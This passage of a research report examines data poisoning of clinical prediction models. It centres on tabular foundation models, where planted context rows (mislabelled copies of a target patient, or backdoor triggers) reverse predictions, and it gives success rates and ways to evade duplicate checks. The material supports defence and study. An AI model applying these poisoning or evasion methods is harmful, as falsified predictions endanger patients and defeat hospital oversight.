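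A reliable log still helps in these cases. Staff may be less willing to falsify records under their own names, and once the hospital suspects somebody, it can list everything that person wrote, remove it and retrain the model. Shared passwords and unattended workstations undermine both benefits. But to detect the false entry, the hospital needs evidence that the doctor doesn't control, such as a second person's confirmation or a death register.

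### Fabricated records in medical research

The Surgisphere affair shows that unverified records can get into a published study. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 patients with COVID-19 that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher death rate. The data supposedly came from 671 hospitals, through a US company called Surgisphere. Readers noticed that the study reported 73 deaths in Australia when the official count was 67. Surgisphere said a hospital in Asia had been listed under Australia by mistake.

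Surgisphere then refused to give independent reviewers the full data, citing confidentiality, and three of the four authors retracted the paper within two weeks of publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere study on the same day. Nobody outside the company has verified that the database was what the company claimed it was.

A hash of Surgisphere's file would have shown only that the file hadn't changed, while signatures from the hospitals would have shown whether those hospitals had supplied any records. The first clear warning came from comparing the data with an independent count of deaths.

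Access to individual rows also makes fabrication easier to find. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and journal editor, reported in 2021 on 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. He judged that 67 of the 153 trials with individual patient data (44%) contained false data, compared with 6 of the 373 trials without it (2%). The two groups are not strictly comparable, because suspicion may have prompted some of the requests for data, and the verdicts were one expert's judgement. But the gap is very large, and a reviewer can see copied blocks of patients in a spreadsheet but not in a table of averages.

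Neither case was an attack on a model, but both are relevant because a federated learning server receives only model updates, much like an editor who sees only summaries. Someone designing poisoned data to pass a filter would also probably avoid mistakes as obvious as duplicated patients.

### Do privacy rules prevent detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law helps attackers. Finding a group of coordinated fake patients requires comparing records across many people, which the main US health privacy law (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict. A hospital may need evidence of wrongdoing to justify the analysis that would produce that evidence. They add that most institutions avoid large-scale anomaly detection on identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

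Abtahi and colleagues also concede that both laws allow some processing for health care operations or legitimate security interests, and they describe the difficulties as "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". This weaker claim is more convincing. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions, which they cite, concern decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing to treat a patient. Leaving a suspicious row out of a training table would rarely have such an effect. One PubMed search found no published reply to their argument.

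Many useful checks need little or no information about who the patients are. A hospital can look for duplicated patterns of missing values after removing names, or count unusual edits by staff account. Comparing records across hospitals is harder, because the same patient may have a different identifier in each.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, allows more organisations to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission from providers of high-risk systems to the organisations that use them, and to other AI systems. The provision concerns bias, not security, but a poisoning attack that harms one demographic group might look like bias, so a hospital could find it while checking for bias.

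### Laws and official advice as of December 2026

The most direct legal duty is in Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. Article 10 also requires providers to manage how they collect data and where the data come from. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular defence or an acceptable poisoning rate. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" doesn't fit a doctor with a valid login well, although the sentence about training data doesn't repeat that phrase.

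Neither article applies yet. The amendment that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices that need an outside assessment.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A model that a private hospital buys in 2027 could therefore remain outside these rules for years.

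Manufacturers also lack most of the technical standards for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

The rules for medical devices may change again. Team-NB, an association of organisations that certify medical devices in Europe, says the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device regulations and the AI Act's list of products. An adviser quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, said the AI requirements would then move into the device regulations, which would take precedence. Parliament was due to vote on the device revision in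 December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

The main US documents on poisoning are advice rather than law. The adversarial machine learning taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates poisoning that harms a model's overall performance from targeted attacks, backdoors and direct tampering with the model. It gives organisations a common vocabulary and describes known defences and their limits.

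In May 2025, US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI data security. It advises organisations to track where data come from, verify them with hashes, sign authorised changes, and keep the provenance record in a signed log that allows additions but no edits. These measures would make it much harder to alter data in storage or in transit, but they would not detect a false entry made by an authorised doctor.

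The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats to AI-enabled devices in draft guidance in January 2025. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, even when final. Abtahi and colleagues criticise the FDA for concentrating on gradual loss of performance instead of deliberate attacks, and they say that EU law also lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing. They are right that Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a test, but it makes protection against poisoning a legal duty. They recommend that regulators require manufacturers to test devices for resistance to poisoning before sale and to report suspected attacks afterwards.

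## What changes when a model reads the table at prediction time?

With most of the checks described so far, a hospital has time to inspect its rows before a model learns from them. A tabular foundation model can instead read the table each time it makes a prediction, so a new row may affect the prediction for the next patient.

### Predicting without training on the table

Developers train a tabular foundation model once, in advance, mostly on artificial tables. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, used about 35 million of them. In each table, the model receives some rows with their outcomes and has to predict the outcomes of others. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise the average of

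−log q_θ(y | x, D)

where D is the set of rows with known outcomes, x is a new row, y is its true outcome, and q_θ is the probability that the model gives to y. The parameters then stay fixed. To use the model, a hospital supplies its own past patients as D, the context, together with a new patient as x.

In recent versions of TabPFN, made by the company Prior Labs, the last step is a weighted vote. As Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, the model condenses each row into a list of numbers and compares the new patient's list with those of the context rows. It gives each context row j a weight a_j, and the weights add up to 1. The predicted probability of an outcome c is the total weight of the rows with that outcome:

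P(c) = Σ a_j, over all rows j with y_j = c

If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two died, the predicted risk of death is 80%. TabICL also condenses the rows, but its last step is a small neural network that reads only the new patient's list, which earlier steps have already adjusted to reflect the context.

Anyone who can write to the context can change a prediction without altering the model. How quickly this happens depends on the set-up. With a frozen context, the hospital fixes the rows once and reuses them, so it can check them before use. Freezing also saves time, because the model can process the context once, store the results, and score new patients in well under a second, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

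With a live context, the model reads a table that staff are still editing. Alparslan notes that some data platforms already let customers run such models directly on their tables. An attacker could add a false row, wait for the prediction, and then delete the row.

Other systems search a large table for the most similar past patients and use only those as the context. *Localized TabICLv2* (Guta, 2026) kept 98.6% of the full model's accuracy this way and answered single queries about 249 times faster. Alparslan points out that such a search is certain to pick an exact copy of the new patient, and that fewer genuine rows are then present to offset it. The search is slightly less certain to pick the copy in Guta's version, because it compares rows after TabICL has mixed the known outcomes into the context rows.

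A false row can affect predictions even in a large table, because a model may be able to pick out one relevant row among thousands. Qu and colleagues designed TabICLv2 to do this. In a simple two-column test, one labelled example represented a small group, and the model correctly classified all 20 new points near it even when the context held 15,000 rows from elsewhere. The same ability could help with rare diseases.

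### Copying the patient whose prediction matters

In November 2026, Alparslan tested the simplest version of this attack on 30 public tables with two outcomes and only numerical columns. Both foundation models predicted well on every table before the attack. The attacker knew the values of one target row but nothing about the model. The attacker replaced one to five random context rows with exact copies of the target row, labelled with the wrong outcome. The context had at most 2,400 rows. In a control arm, the copies had the true outcome.

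Alparslan also trained three ordinary models on the same poisoned rows, including CatBoost, a tree ensemble similar to XGBoost. The table shows the percentage of previously correct predictions that the copies reversed, averaged over all 30 datasets and for each of the two closest to clinical data. Those two are a mammography dataset and the dataset of 569 breast tumours that Paudice and colleagues used.

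| Data and number of copies | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 tables, 1 copy | 53 | 65 | 98.7 | 52 | 1.8 |
| All 30 tables, 2 copies | 79 | 90 | 99 | 80 | 3 |
| All 30 tables, 3 copies | 94 | 97 | 99 | 93 | 5 |
| Mammography, 1 copy | 20 | 29 | 86 | 43 | 3 |
| Mammography, 3 copies | 86 | 84 | 86 | 86 | 3 |
| Breast tumours, 1 copy | 43 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
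| Breast tumours, 3 copies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 11 |

The false outcome caused the reversals, since copies with the true outcome reversed only one prediction in the study. A single true copy corrected 79% of TabICL's mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's. Predictions for other rows barely changed, and the area under the ROC curve moved by at most 0.001 on average.

The random forest was the easiest to fool, probably because of its default settings. With bagging, each row is used to train about 63% of the trees, and the trees keep splitting until every leaf contains only one outcome. A patient always lands in the same leaf as an exact copy, so about 63% of the trees predict the attacker's outcome, which is enough to win the vote. A single copy failed only on target rows that had a genuine duplicate with the true outcome.

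A hospital could reduce this risk by requiring larger leaves. With a minimum of 20 rows per leaf, one copy would make up at most a twentieth of a leaf. Alparslan tested only the default settings and notes that more strongly regularised models might hold up better. Logistic regression resisted the attack because it fits one set of coefficients to the whole table, but it was also the least accurate model when there was no attack.

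Foundation models are therefore no easier to mislead than some ordinary models. The main difference is timing, because a copied row can affect a foundation model's next prediction but has no effect on a hospital's random forest until the hospital retrains it.

### How one copy changes the answer

In TabPFN, one copy usually doesn't win the vote alone. The table below shows average shares of the vote for target rows whose predictions the attack reversed. The first two lines cover the same rows, and the third covers the larger group whose predictions three copies reversed.

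| Copies | Weight of the copies | Weight of genuine rows with the wrong outcome | Weight of rows with the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11% | 89% |
| 1 | 31% | 45% | 23% |
| 3 | 72% | 24% | 4% |

If one copy had taken 31% of the vote and reduced every other row's weight in proportion, the wrong outcome would have received 31% + 0.69 × 11%, or about 39%, and the true outcome would still have won. The copy changes the prediction because it also alters how the model compares the patient with genuine rows, which quadruples the weight of the genuine rows with the wrong outcome.

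In TabICL, the copy changes the vector that represents the target row. A single successful copy turns this vector by about 39 degrees towards the average of the wrong class. Among the 25 genuine rows most similar to the target, it raises the number with the wrong outcome from about one to about 21. The class averages hardly move, so a defence that monitored them would probably miss the attack.

### Searching for duplicates in clinical tables

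Alparslan proposes that, before each prediction, software check for context rows that match the new row in every column. In the experiment, this check found every copy. Without an attack, it raised an alarm for 2% of test rows on average.

The false alarm rate varied widely around that average, from practically zero on 19 of the 30 tables to 29% on the mammography table. A hospital making 200 predictions a day would get about 4 false alarms a day at the average rate and 59 at the mammography rate. A single repeated record probably caused most of the mammography alarms, because one target row had 708 exact duplicates in a context of 2,400 rows.

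Clinical tables may have many duplicates if they record values coarsely. A table with eight age bands, two sexes, three types of admission, five heart-rate bands and four lactate bands has 960 possible combinations. If all of them were equally common, about 92% of new patients would match at least one of 2,400 past patients. With 17 precise measurements, very few new patients would have a match. Duplicates are also common in some automatically collected data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* reports that about 41% of the rows in one network-traffic dataset were exact duplicates.

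A defender could raise an alarm only when the matching rows have different outcomes. This would have removed all the false alarms on Alparslan's wine and spam tables, but none on the mammography table, where the duplicates had both outcomes. It would also miss the attack on any patient without a genuine duplicate, because the matching rows would then all have the same false outcome.

Genuine duplicates make the attack harder. In Alparslan's experiment, 17 target rows had at least one genuine duplicate, and adding a single false copy reversed none of their predictions. If 40 past patients have the same entries as a new patient and 12 of them died, adding one false survivor lowers the death rate among them only from 30% to 29%. The check therefore raises the most false alarms in tables where one false copy does the least harm.

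When the check finds matching rows, a hospital's software could repeat the prediction without them and alert staff only if the answer changes. This could reduce the number of alarms and needs no retraining, but Alparslan did not test it.

Repeat visits cause a different problem. A returning patient may have the same age band, weight and diagnoses as last time, with slightly different blood results. An exact-match check would not flag the earlier visit, but it would also fail to flag an attacker's copy with the heart rate changed from 118 to 119. Alparslan acknowledges that near-copies would escape the check, but did not measure how well they work as an attack.

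A duplicate check that allows small differences would catch more near-copies, but it would also flag more genuine repeat visits. The patient identifier could help separate them. An earlier visit by the same patient would be a good explanation for a close match, whereas 17 almost identical measurements under another patient's identifier would be suspicious. An attacker who can write a false identifier could still make a copy look like a repeat visit.

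Missing fields make matching harder still. Many databases and programming languages don't treat two empty values as equal, so a check that ignored this would miss an exact copy of any patient record with an empty field. That probably includes nearly every patient in the MIMIC-III mortality data. Treating empty fields as equal fixes this, but two nearly empty records may then match by accident.

An attacker could also delete one value from the copy so that it no longer matches exactly. TabPFN-3 receives a marker for every empty field, so the deletion would also change the model's input somewhat. Only testing could show how much of the attack's effect would remain. Because of these markers, a pattern of empty fields could also serve as a trigger, as it did in the attack by Joe and colleagues on models trained in the usual way.

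### Attacks that don't copy the patient

A duplicate check would also miss a backdoor planted in the context, because the poisoned rows share only the trigger with the new patient's row. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also from November 2026, tested such a backdoor on two network-traffic datasets. The attacker added a trigger to some rows of malicious traffic and labelled them harmless.

With 10 such rows in a context of 2,000, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% of the time against TabICL on the first dataset. On the second, the figures were 100% and 99.7%. Clean accuracy stayed above 99% even when the attacker poisoned a fifth of the context.

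The main trigger set the chosen columns to 10 standard deviations above their average, which a range check should catch. The attack success rate for XGBoost was zero, but XGBoost had trained on the clean rows, so this result does not measure its resistance.

The study also tested an attacker who can only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows enter the context. The attacker filled up to a fifth of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class, such as harmless traffic that looks malicious. This caused no systematic harm. With a fifth of the context chosen this way, average accuracy on each dataset was less than 0.2 percentage points below its starting level. Accuracy on the hardest tenth of the test rows showed no consistent decline either.

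This result is encouraging but may not apply to hospitals. Accuracy was already above 99% in these tests, and predicting death is much harder. The attacker also had to choose equal numbers of rows from each class. An attacker who could leave out most patients who died after a high lactate result would have more influence.

As with other models, random errors do much less damage than deliberately chosen ones. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave TabPFN artificial tables of 6,000 rows with up to 35% of the outcomes made wrong at random, and its area under the ROC curve remained high.

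### How XGBoost compares on the same corrupted rows

Alparslan did not test XGBoost, but Biloš, Wilson and colleagues did in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (May 2026). They gave two foundation models corrupted contexts and fitted XGBoost and an ordinary neural network to the same rows. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over 24 datasets.

| Corruption | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | XGBoost | Neural network |
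|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of the most central rows | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.8 | −2.8 |
| Flip labels near the boundary between classes | −1.9 | −1.2 | −2.3 | −2.9 |
| Add a mislabelled row at the centre of a class | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Replace each value with its rank in the column | −8.0 | −10.1 | −7.6 | −4.3 |

Both foundation models started out more accurate than XGBoost and lost less accuracy under all three label attacks. Biloš and colleagues argue that flipping the labels of central rows exploits the way foundation models compare rows, because the neural network lost less accuracy than those models did. But XGBoost lost more, so the weakness is not specific to foundation models.

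The result for ranks needs a different explanation. A decision tree's splits depend only on the order of the values, so converting values to ranks consistently should not affect XGBoost. Its loss of 7.6 points suggests that the test ranked the context and the new rows separately, which would put them on different scales. If so, the test is more like a laboratory changing its units than like poisoning.

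A mislabelled row at the centre of a class barely affected overall accuracy, whereas one mislabelled copy of a patient's row usually reversed the prediction for that patient. Tests of average accuracy therefore can't rule out an attack on one person in either foundation models or XGBoost.

### Why access control, logs and checks need one another

Alparslan recommends controlling who can write to the context, recording what the model read for each prediction, and checking the context before each prediction, which agrees with NIST's guidance. Each measure covers gaps in the others. Access control keeps most people out, but some staff must be able to record outcomes. A duplicate check can catch an exact copy that one of them writes, but it would miss a near-copy or a trigger. A log of what the model read lets investigators find those rows later, even if the attacker has deleted them.

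The log must cover both the table and the programs that select rows for the context, because anyone who can change those programs can choose what the model reads. Storing 2,400 eight-byte row numbers would take about 19 kilobytes per prediction, or 1.4 gigabytes a year at 200 predictions a day. The hospital would also have to keep old versions of every row, since a row number is of little use once somebody has overwritten the row.

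With such a log, the hospital can repeat any past prediction. It can also leave out one staff account's rows at a time to see whether the answer changes. If removing a single account's rows reverses a confident prediction, somebody should examine those rows. This test might reveal near-copies and triggers that a duplicate check misses, although borderline predictions will sometimes change even when the removed rows are legitimate.

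A waiting period would make copying harder, because an attacker normally has to know a patient's values to copy them. The hospital could exclude every row created or edited after staff took the new patient's measurements. It would lose little useful data, because deaths and readmissions take days or weeks to become known anyway. The delay would not stop an attacker who could predict the values or who had planted a trigger months earlier.

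The voting methods used in certified defences could also work here, with the foundation model making a separate prediction from each part of the context. Besides the conditions described earlier, the guarantee would require that the model's pretraining used none of the hospital's data. Voting would need much less computation than usual because no model has to be trained on each part, but each part would still contain few deaths. None of these studies tested voting, waiting periods or predictions repeated without one account's rows.
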